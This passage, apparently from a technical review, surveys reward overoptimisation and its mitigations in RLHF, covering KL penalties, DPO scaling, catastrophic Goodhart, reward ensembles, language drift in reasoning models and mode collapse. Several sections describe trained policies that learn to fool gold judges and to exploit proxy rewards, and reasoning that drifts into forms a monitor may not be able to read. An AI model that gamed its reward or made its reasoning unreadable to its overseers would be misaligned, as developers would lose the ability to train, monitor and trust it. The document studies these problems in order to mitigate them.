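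Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to prevent reward hacking, because the policies trained with them kept earning higher gold scores. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to fool the gold judge as well. Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did little to predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it was 87.8 for the largest direct judge and 89.3 for the larger of the two main reasoning judges. Experiments with a gold model depend on its scores being right, and enough optimisation can make those scores unreliable too.

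*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides the best evidence for the KL penalty. The table compares Qwen2.5 models trained without a penalty, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularisation, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward on the theory that such peaks are often errors. The first three rows show the percentage of wins against reference responses, and the rest show percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

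| Reward and policy size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model, 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Answer and format check, 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Answer and format check, 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

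The penalty helped with both kinds of learned score but not with the rule-based check. The huge difference in the fifth row may overstate its value, because accuracy in unpenalised runs with a model as judge can peak early and then collapse, and stopping at the peak would have avoided part of the loss. The first three rows are more informative because all of those runs used early stopping, so the penalty's lead of 4 to 9 points must come from something else. Some of it may come from tuning, since the penalised runs had one more setting to search over.

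A penalty can also preserve hacks. At the closed-form optimum, two responses with the same reward keep their relative frequencies from the reference. If a flawed check accepts both correct answers and hacks, the penalty therefore holds the policy to the reference's mixture of the two. In one setting of the small experiments in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty made hacks rarer than in that mixture. Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. In other settings, training made hacks more common than in the mixture, so pulling the policy back towards it would help.

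### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids reinforcement learning and trains the policy on the human comparisons themselves. It rearranges the closed-form optimum to express the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every response to a prompt. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, training minimises

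$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. There is no separate proxy to exploit, so one might expect overoptimisation to disappear.

The KL penalty does not stop reward hacking. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of β, which sets the strength of the penalty, for each method. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best only a quarter of the way through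 the first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest one trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

This probably happens because the loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. It constrains the difference between two log-ratios but not where the remaining probability goes, so the policy can reduce the loss while moving probability to texts that nobody compared. The policy's accuracy in ranking held-out pairs also barely predicted the quality of the texts it generated.

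Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

### How much can a KL budget buy?

The rising part of these curves has a simple theoretical limit. Let $R$ be any reward, $\mu$ its average on the reference's texts and $K$ the policy's KL divergence from the reference. The closed-form result gives the best score any policy can reach on the penalised objective, $\beta \log Z$. With the penalty weight set to 1 and $t(R - \mu)$ as the reward, for any $t > 0$, this says that

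$$t\, \Delta - K \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[ e^{t(R-\mu)} \big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the policy's gain in average reward. If rewards on the reference's texts are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the right side equals $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every positive $t$, and the right side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, so

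$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

Ideal policies reach this limit, as the earlier calculation for normal rewards showed, and no policy can exceed it. Best-of-n comes close. With 1,000 normal draws, the best averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while the limit at the same KL divergence (5.9 nats) is 3.44.

The same argument applies when $R$ is the gold reward instead of the proxy. Applied to $-R$, it shows that under these assumptions a KL limit also limits how far the average gold reward can fall. The bound is loose, since at 10 nats the average could still drop by 4.5 standard deviations.

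Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to this picture. In their model, a large set of possible responses have independent, normally distributed gold rewards, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them relevant. The developer has $M$ comparisons. These involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the data contain no information about the rest, which are worth $\mu$ on average. The policy can then do no better than pick the best of the roughly $2pM$ relevant responses that it knows something about. The largest of $m$ normal draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, which leads to a second limit alongside the first:

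$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a policy that comes within a constant factor of this limit, using comparisons of every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. Apart from constants, the achievable gain therefore grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. The KL budget should grow with $\log(pM)$, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 extra nats. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one cannot increase the true reward further.

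They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot comparison site and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons, then recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could achieve on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They selected responses by best-of-n and by tilting, which reweights the sampled responses according to the closed-form optimum. The table shows the share of variance in these peak rewards under tilting that each of four formulas of the form $a + b f(M)$ explained.

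| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, exact | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Returns to more data clearly diminish fast, and the two logarithmic formulas fit far better than the others. The evidence for the square root is weaker. With the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well, and the square root fitted better by a statistically significant margin only for the larger proxies with exact labels. (About a third of the noisy labels differed from the exact ones.) The fits also test only the dependence on $M$, not the joint law.

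The theory has two further limits when applied to training. First, best-of-n and tilting reweight texts that the reference wrote, but a policy under training may find texts that the reference would almost never produce. Second, the theory gives the largest achievable gain, which requires a proxy that makes ideal use of the data. The expected gold and proxy rewards are equal for such a proxy, so the law explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses.

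### Catastrophic Goodhart

The square-root limit depends on the normal distribution's thin tails. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied proxies whose errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$.

Suppose that a text from the reference scores above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, so that one text in $10^{12}$ scores above a million. Let the policy write such texts with probability 0.001 and otherwise behave like the reference. Its divergence is

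$$0.001 \log \frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999 \log \frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-12}} \approx 0.0207 - 0.0010 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

and its expected proxy reward rises by at least 1,000. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this is 0.002. With a thin tail of $e^{-t}$, the same shift would cost about 1,000 nats.

In the general proof, a policy raises the probability of scoring above $t$ to $c/t$ for some constant $c$. In the limit of large $t$, this adds at least $c$ to the expected reward. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is roughly $\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{1}{P(t)}$ nats, where $P(t)$ is the reference's probability of scoring above $t$. For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases. Some policy therefore earns an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If true quality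 has thin tails, this policy's texts are on average no better than the reference's. The $Z$ in the closed-form optimum is infinite, so no best policy exists at any β.

The name comes from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation yields no true benefit, not necessarily that the outputs do harm. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training would find one depends on how it explores.

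Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, although the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored about 1.9 above the chat model's average but had a log-probability of −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward while adding 13 nats of KL divergence. Stronger searches might find worse cases, but this one found no way to gain a large reward with little KL divergence.

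Rewards with a fixed maximum, such as a verifier's score of 0 or 1, prevent this failure but still allow ordinary hacking, as happened with the faulty judge that overrated bad outputs by a single point. Capping a reward can also misstate the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program, which training would not teach to avoid huge losses if the reward ignored them.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if a proxy's errors are thin-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues similarly derived that, with independent, normally distributed noise, true reward rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in proxy reward, which is one half if quality and noise vary equally. Yet their gold scores fell, probably because the errors depend on quality, so the texts that a proxy overrates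 most are also worse than average. For instance, a reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

### Other divergences

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that restricting a policy to a smaller region still leaves it maximising a wrong reward. One response to this objection is to choose a better region.

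KL penalises the shift in the heavy-tailed example only lightly because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence, $\sum_y (\pi(y) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))^2 / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, depends on the ratio itself. The shift with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about a million. If the reward has a finite standard deviation $\sigma$ under the reference, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$, even when the tail is heavy. A tail of exactly $1/t^2$ falls just outside this guarantee because its variance is infinite. The guarantee does not show that training works better with chi-squared, and Kwa and colleagues did not find the danger it addresses in current reward models. They also mention a proposal by Laidlaw and colleagues to regularise which states the policy visits instead of its actions, but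 note that the weakness remains if the measure is still KL.

### Staying where the reward model has data

A policy can be far from the reference and still write texts similar to those the reward model was trained on. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the reward model to predict both the score and which tokens occur at each point in its training data. The paper's method, BSPO, gives the lowest possible value to tokens that these data do not support and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged.

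The reward model was less reliable when responses contained unsupported tokens. It agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between responses made up only of supported tokens. With unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above chance. During ordinary training, unsupported tokens became much more common just as overoptimisation began.

Dai and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter policy and used proxies of 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward kept rising and ended higher than that of plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a cap on the proxy reward, and two kinds of reward ensemble. BSPO also avoided overoptimisation at divergences where runs with a KL penalty had already failed. But it cannot correct the proxy's score for responses that the data supports. For example, the labellers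 who preferred copied summaries would have produced data in which copying was fully supported.

### Reward ensembles and better reward models

An ensemble combines several reward models and gives a text a high score only when they agree. Dai and colleagues tested two versions with four models each, one that took the lowest score and one that subtracted a penalty for disagreement. Overoptimisation still occurred with both. Dai and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members can make the same mistake on unfamiliar text. Shared mistakes are to be expected when the models learn from the same labels. For example, four classifiers trained on the Sudoku grids in which every grid ending in 7 was labelled "valid" would probably all learn that pattern.

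*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a single reward model to compress each response into a noisy internal summary that keeps what predicts the preference and discards the rest, so that incidental features such as length have less influence. In simulations with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a seven-billion-parameter gold model, the researchers deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels. The standard reward model led to marked overoptimisation, while with InfoRM the gold and proxy scores both kept rising. InfoRM also did better than a KL penalty and an ensemble. As with BSPO, the gold score could still peak with more training than they tried.

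### Fresh preference data

Developers can also collect new comparisons on the policy's current texts and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit. Divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, each with a new reward model. If every stage follows the same law and the distances add up, each one contributes $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log \frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total is

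$$R = d\,\big(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \log k\big)$$

In the example with constants 1 and 0.5, four stages raise the gold score at $d = 2.72$ from 1.36 to 3.24. The peak is four times as high and occurs at four times the distance. These results are calculated, not measured. The calculation must be wrong for large $k$, since it implies that the peak grows without limit as developers add stages. It also leaves out labelling mistakes that new data from the same people would repeat. The earlier experiments with envelope sampling, which labels an optimised policy's outputs, support the basic idea.

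### Knowing when to stop

If the KL penalty acts mainly like early stopping, stopping early is simpler. However, the proxy score cannot show when to stop, because it keeps rising after the gold score peaks. Dai and colleagues tested a cap on the proxy score. They first found the score at which overoptimisation seemed to begin, then held the policy near it. The proxy score stayed near this threshold, but the gold score kept changing, so the same proxy score could correspond to different levels of quality.

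Miao and colleagues propose detecting overoptimisation from the compressed summaries inside their reward model, InfoRM. Overoptimised responses appeared there as outliers, far from the starting model's responses. An index of this separation needs no gold model, so a developer could stop training when the index jumps. Miao and colleagues did not see such outliers in reward models without the compression step, so only developers who train their reward model this way can use the signal. Others need periodic human ratings or a separate judge that was not used to train the policy.

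## Why does the language drift away from ordinary human use?

A model's language can drift because strange text earns a higher score, as when Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment classifier gave its highest scores to strings of adverbs. A better scoring method would stop this kind of drift. But language can also drift when the scores are correct, because a reward for the outcome doesn't depend on the words that lead to it. If the reward depends only on the final answer to a mathematics problem, a clear solution and a garbled one with the same answer earn the same reward.

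### A reward that ignores the wording

Suppose the reward depends only on the final answer. Without a KL penalty, every policy that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, whatever language it reasons in. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's relative frequencies among responses that earn the same reward, so it answers correctly more often than the reference but words its solutions the same way. Training may never reach this optimum, and a small β pulls the policy only weakly towards the reference's wording.

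Wording can drift even when the reward does not depend on it. One cause is that the wording of a successful solution shares the credit for its success. Suppose a policy opens its solutions in one of two ways, and 80% succeed either way. On average, neither opening earns more reward, but in any one batch one opening will by chance appear in more of the successes, and the update makes that opening more likely. The next batch starts from the new probabilities, and nothing pulls them back. Drift can also have a direction if unusual wording helps with the task.

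### When "punk" means "child"

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) presents a game that makes drift easy to measure. One model translates a French photo caption into English, and another translates that English into German. The first model's reward is the log-probability that the second assigns to the correct German caption. Nothing scores the English during training, but it can be compared with human English captions.

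Both models started as ordinary translators trained on TED talks. Lee and colleagues then trained the French–English model with REINFORCE, and the English–German model by maximum likelihood on the English it received from the French–English model, so the two could adapt to each other. The researchers also had to cap the length of the English, because the French–English model tended to repeat a token instead of ending its message.

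| Training on the game | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| English–German model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image term | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language-model term | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with both terms | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training both models improved the German but ruined the English. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the English message began "a old teaching black watching on the table table table". The German output was correct except that it changed the jacket to a shirt. Common words became rarer, possibly because they do little to distinguish one caption from another.

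Words also changed meaning. In one run, the model wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", and the second model correctly translated "punk" as "kind", the German for child. No training data linked the two words, so the models must have developed this use during the game.

The language-model term adds $\beta_{\mathrm{LM}} \log p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\text{message})$ to the reward, where $p_{\mathrm{LM}}$ comes from a separate model of English (trained on Wikipedia text for the results above). This model is not given the French, so any fluent sentence scores well, even one about democracy when the French caption is about elephants. With the term, the policy reproduced 72% of determiners such as "the" on a set of TED talks, up from 57%. The share for verbs barely changed, from 17% to 18%, and the share for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%.

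The term also made the policy overuse frequent tokens, especially quotation marks, as one would expect from a KL penalty without its entropy part. A full penalty towards the original translator, which Lee and colleagues did not test, might have protected meaning better, because the translator's probabilities depend on the French sentence.

Lee and colleagues used photographs to constrain the messages' meaning. An image-retrieval model trained on English captions scored how well each message matched the picture. A message about a punk scores poorly against a photograph of a child, and they saw no such swaps in runs with both terms. The share of verbs rose to 26% and that of adjectives to 33%. The image term did little on its own, probably because a jumble of the right nouns can still match a picture. Training with both terms also produced better German than unconstrained training, so limiting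 drift improved task performance in this game.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, kept the English intact in the same game without photographs or an outside language model. They took the idea from research on how human languages evolve, in which learners who hear only a limited number of examples pick up a language's regular patterns more easily than its irregular ones. Their procedure has five steps:

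1. Copy the current pair of models, the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers on the game for 4,000 updates. Their German improves, and their English begins to drift.
3. Let the French–English teacher translate the training captions, and train the French–English student to imitate these translations for 200 updates.
4. Freeze that student and train the English–German student for 300 updates, so that it adapts to the new English.
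5. Go back to step 1 with the updated students.

The method relies on the short imitation phase, which should be long enough for the student to learn what the teacher does consistently but too short for it to copy the teacher's quirks. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

In the table, surprise is the average negative log-probability of the English under that language model. The last column shows how often an image model could pick the right photograph out of 20, given only the English.

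| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Surprise | Right photograph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 15.7 | 2.49 | 21.9 |
| Game only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 5.33 | 9.7 |
| Game plus human translations, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 2.59 | 23.7 |
| Game plus human translations, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 2.51 | 23.5 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 2.15 | 21.7 |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and kept the English as good as it was at the start. But mixing human translations into the training scored within a point of it when their weight was well tuned, and 22 human judges showed no significant preference between the two. Seeded iterated learning has the practical advantage of needing no human translations after the start and no weight to tune.

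Seeded iterated learning has to keep running because the game itself never starts to reward ordinary English. When Lu and colleagues stopped using the method after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training, the English began to deteriorate at once while the German kept improving.

Lu and colleagues used an estimator that passes gradients from the second model back through the sampled words, rather than policy gradients, so this kind of drift comes from the objective and not from REINFORCE in particular. They also tried a KL penalty towards a language model of English captions, but it made both the English and the German worse than with no penalty, which they attributed to the penalty's entropy term. The caption model was not given the French either, so the result is little evidence about a penalty towards the policy's own starting point.

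### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Something similar happens in reasoning models, where the chain of thought takes the place of the English message. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starting from a model that had learned only to predict text. The reward covered only the final answer and the layout of the response. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same solution.

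The language drifted despite a KL penalty. The penalty's weight was only 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference policy with the current policy every 400 updates. The penalty therefore restrained the policy between replacements but did not limit how far it could move in total over 10,400 updates.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. A solution with 90% of its words in that language receives 0.1 less reward than one entirely in it. In a test on a seven-billion-parameter model, consistency declined steadily without this reward but remained stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly, which Guo and colleagues accepted in exchange for more readable output.

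*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which a reward for accuracy alone drove language consistency to zero, and adding a consistency term restored it with no loss of accuracy. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) warns that GRPO with verifiable rewards may amplify the imbalance between languages in the original model. This is plausible, and the drift would then be towards the model's stronger language. If a model solves 60% of problems when it reasons in English and 40% in Greek, a reward for correct answers favours English.

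A language-consistency reward only counts words in the target language, so nonsense in that language can still score well. Bilingual people switch between languages, so mixing them is a fairly mild departure from ordinary human use.

### Does the model use its illegible reasoning?

Some reasoning is unreadable in any language. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) examined 14 models. The open models DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and stray foreign characters in their reasoning, then gave a coherent final response. Claude models' reasoning was notably more legible.

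Training may not explain all of the drift. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note, repeated the R1 experiment with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score was 2.30 instead of 4.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. The first company's set-up probably produced part of the nonsense.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, cite Jose's finding that removing the illegible passages considerably lowers accuracy, and take it as a sign that the model can use them. The finding is suggestive, but removing text also makes the context unlike the model's training contexts, which could lower accuracy by itself.

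The odd language may have more than one explanation. OpenAI's o3 wrote phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on the essay *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that this is an efficient code, because such a code would be unlikely to repeat a word, and attributes it to the lack of any incentive to write like a human. But *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which plans its moves in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 in an algebraic shorthand it invented. Such a compact notation could well be useful.

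### A KL penalty against tandem training

Jiao and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty keeps a model's reasoning close to what the starting model would write. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics and measured how unlikely its reasoning was under the starting model, in nats per token.

The KL penalty has been compared with tandem training, in which the policy and a frozen copy of the original model write each solution together. At every word boundary, a coin flip determines which of them writes next. The reward is based on the joint solution, but only the policy's tokens contribute to the update. If the policy writes something that the frozen copy cannot continue, the pair is more likely to fail, so the reward now depends on the wording.

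| Training | Solved in at least one of four attempts (%) | Surprise to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, best checkpoint | 55.6 | 0.129 |
| GRPO, stopped at update 120 | 53.1 | 0.114 |
| GRPO with KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 55.2 | 0.131 |
| GRPO with KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 50.2 | 0.114 |
| Tandem training | 54.9 | 0.118 |

The KL penalty made no visible difference at β = 0.001, the value used for R1-Zero. At β = 0.1, it made the reasoning more predictable but lowered accuracy by more than five points. Stopping plain GRPO early made the reasoning equally predictable and lowered accuracy by about half as much, but this comparison is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of around two points. Tandem training achieved most of the gain in predictability with no clear loss of accuracy.

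When Jiao and colleagues later had each trained model alternate whole steps with the original model, the tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of its solo score and the GRPO model kept 94.3%. These results all measure whether the original model can follow the reasoning, and people may find different things hard to follow.

### Sullivan and Koller's theorems

Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a policy as

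$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big( P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x) \big) \big]$$

where $P_{\mathrm{human}}$ is the unknown distribution of human reasoning and answers. The human distribution comes first, the opposite order to the usual penalty, so the average runs over what people would write and not over what the policy writes. This matters a great deal for what counts as drift. A policy that writes like a human 99% of the time and produces gibberish otherwise has a drift of only about 0.01 nats. A policy that always gives the same perfectly ordinary solution to a problem has infinite drift, because it never writes the other solutions that people might.

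They prove three results, for rewards that depend only on the final answer.

Reinforcement learning allows unlimited drift if a training run is defined as any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls. The proof mixes the starting model with a policy that always gives the best answer after the least human-like reasoning possible. As the share of the second policy approaches 1, the reward does not fall and the drift grows without limit. The theorem does not show that real training produces such runs.

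**Supervised training on worked solutions has a finite limit.** This is expected, because its loss covers the reasoning as well as the answer and uses the same order of KL divergence as their measure, with the data first. The limit can be enormous, because it grows with the largest ratio of any text's probability in human language to its probability in the training data.

Any cap on drift lowers the best achievable reward. A policy earns the maximum reward only if it gives the best answer every time. Because people sometimes give other answers, such a policy has infinite drift, so every policy with finite drift earns less than the maximum.

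### Experiments on GSM8K

The theorems do not establish when drift occurs in practice. Sullivan and Koller suspected that it occurs when a model learns new skills. If the original model can already solve a task, training only has to make existing behaviour more common, but if the model has to discover new ways of reasoning, it may also discover new ways of writing.

Sullivan and Koller trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, using supervised training and a variant of GRPO, with five random seeds for each method. To measure legibility, they adapted a test from Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito's *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026). Three other small models received the first part of a solution, without the question, and predicted its final answer. Sullivan and Koller repeated this with cuts at every tenth of the text and computed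 the area between the curves for the two training methods. A negative value means the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training (%) | 8 | 3 | 61 |
| After reinforcement learning (%) | 23 | 12 | 79 |
| After supervised training (%) | 32 | 24 | 63 |
| Legibility difference, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
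| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

The accuracy before training counts a correct answer even if the model then went on to invent further questions, as all three models did. Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain under the stricter scoring used in training came from learning to stop after answering. Its reasoning was about as easy to follow after reinforcement learning as after supervised training. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and their reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning.

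The drift was mild. When asked what a dog's grooming costs after a discount, the Llama model wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100", then reached the right price. Two checks suggested that the models used their reasoning. The models generally assigned their answers a higher probability when given more of the reasoning, and a lower one when Sullivan and Koller replaced it with reasoning from another problem.

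Llama and Gemma models trained with different seeds were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, which suggests that each run drifted in its own direction. If this holds for larger models, a monitor may be unable to interpret the model it watches, even if both were trained on the same tasks.

The results fit the hypothesis, but only three models were tested, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting accuracy. The baseline is also supervised training on clear human solutions, not the models before training, so part of the difference may come from supervised training making the text easier to follow.

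### Does limiting drift limit reward?

Sullivan and Koller's third theorem is much weaker than the conclusion they draw from it, that developers cannot keep reasoning legible without harming performance at the frontier. The theorem does not quantify the loss in performance, and its measure of drift includes changes in the answers.

Suppose people answer a problem correctly 90% of the time. Take a policy that words its correct and incorrect solutions exactly as people do, but is correct with probability $q$. Its drift is

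$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{q} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{1 - q}$$

The drift is 0.14 nats at $q = 0.99$ and 1.06 nats at $q = 0.999999$. A cap of 1.06 nats would therefore reduce the reward by at most one millionth, and no sentence would have to look strange. If people solve only one problem in 1,000, a policy that is right 99.9% of the time must drift by 6.9 nats, but its wording can still be entirely ordinary.

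Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that if a model keeps human-like reasoning and reaches the right answer on a problem people get wrong, it must have changed what the reasoning means. This is true of a model that writes the usual mistaken reasoning and then a correct answer, but not of one that writes correct reasoning that people rarely produce, in words they would understand.

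The theorem was not tested experimentally, but the other experiments give some idea of how much constraining the language reduces performance. A strong KL penalty lowered performance by more than five points, and DeepSeek's consistency reward lowered it slightly. Tandem training caused no clear loss, and in the translation game the constraints improved the German. A strong KL penalty probably does more harm because it restrains every change in the reasoning, including the changes that produce correct answers, whereas the other methods act mainly on how the model expresses its reasoning.

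## Why do outputs become less varied?

In mode collapse, the policy concentrates on a few responses although many others are as good. The model may still write clear English and answer correctly, but it gives nearly the same answer every time. This can happen because the objective favours a narrow distribution, in which case even perfect training would produce one. Alternatively, the training process may narrow the policy even though a more varied one would score just as well.

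### What pass@k reveals

Average accuracy can hide the loss, because a model can become more accurate and less varied at once. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $\rho$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - \rho)^k$$

Suppose one policy solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves one problem and never the other. Both have an average pass@1 of 0.5. The first policy's average pass@8 is 0.996, but the second's is still 0.5 because its extra attempts only repeat the same results.

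Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, found that small models trained on GSM8K came to produce a single line of reasoning for each question during supervised training. As a result, pass@1 rose while pass@k for larger $k$ fell. Further training with PPO kept raising pass@1 but could still lower pass@k. Supervised training can therefore also reduce variety, and a policy may have little left when reinforcement learning starts. Averaging the parameters of an early and a late supervised checkpoint recovered almost all of the lost pass@k, and the averaged model was also a better starting point for GRPO.

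However, pass@k cannot detect a model that always gives the same correct answer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al. (2026) built a benchmark of problems with several solutions, along with programs that check each answer and identify which solution it is. On one set of graph-colouring problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right in all 1,024 attempts, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.

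### What the objective asks for

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of responses under this policy and concludes that the optimal policy for the usual objective produces little variety.

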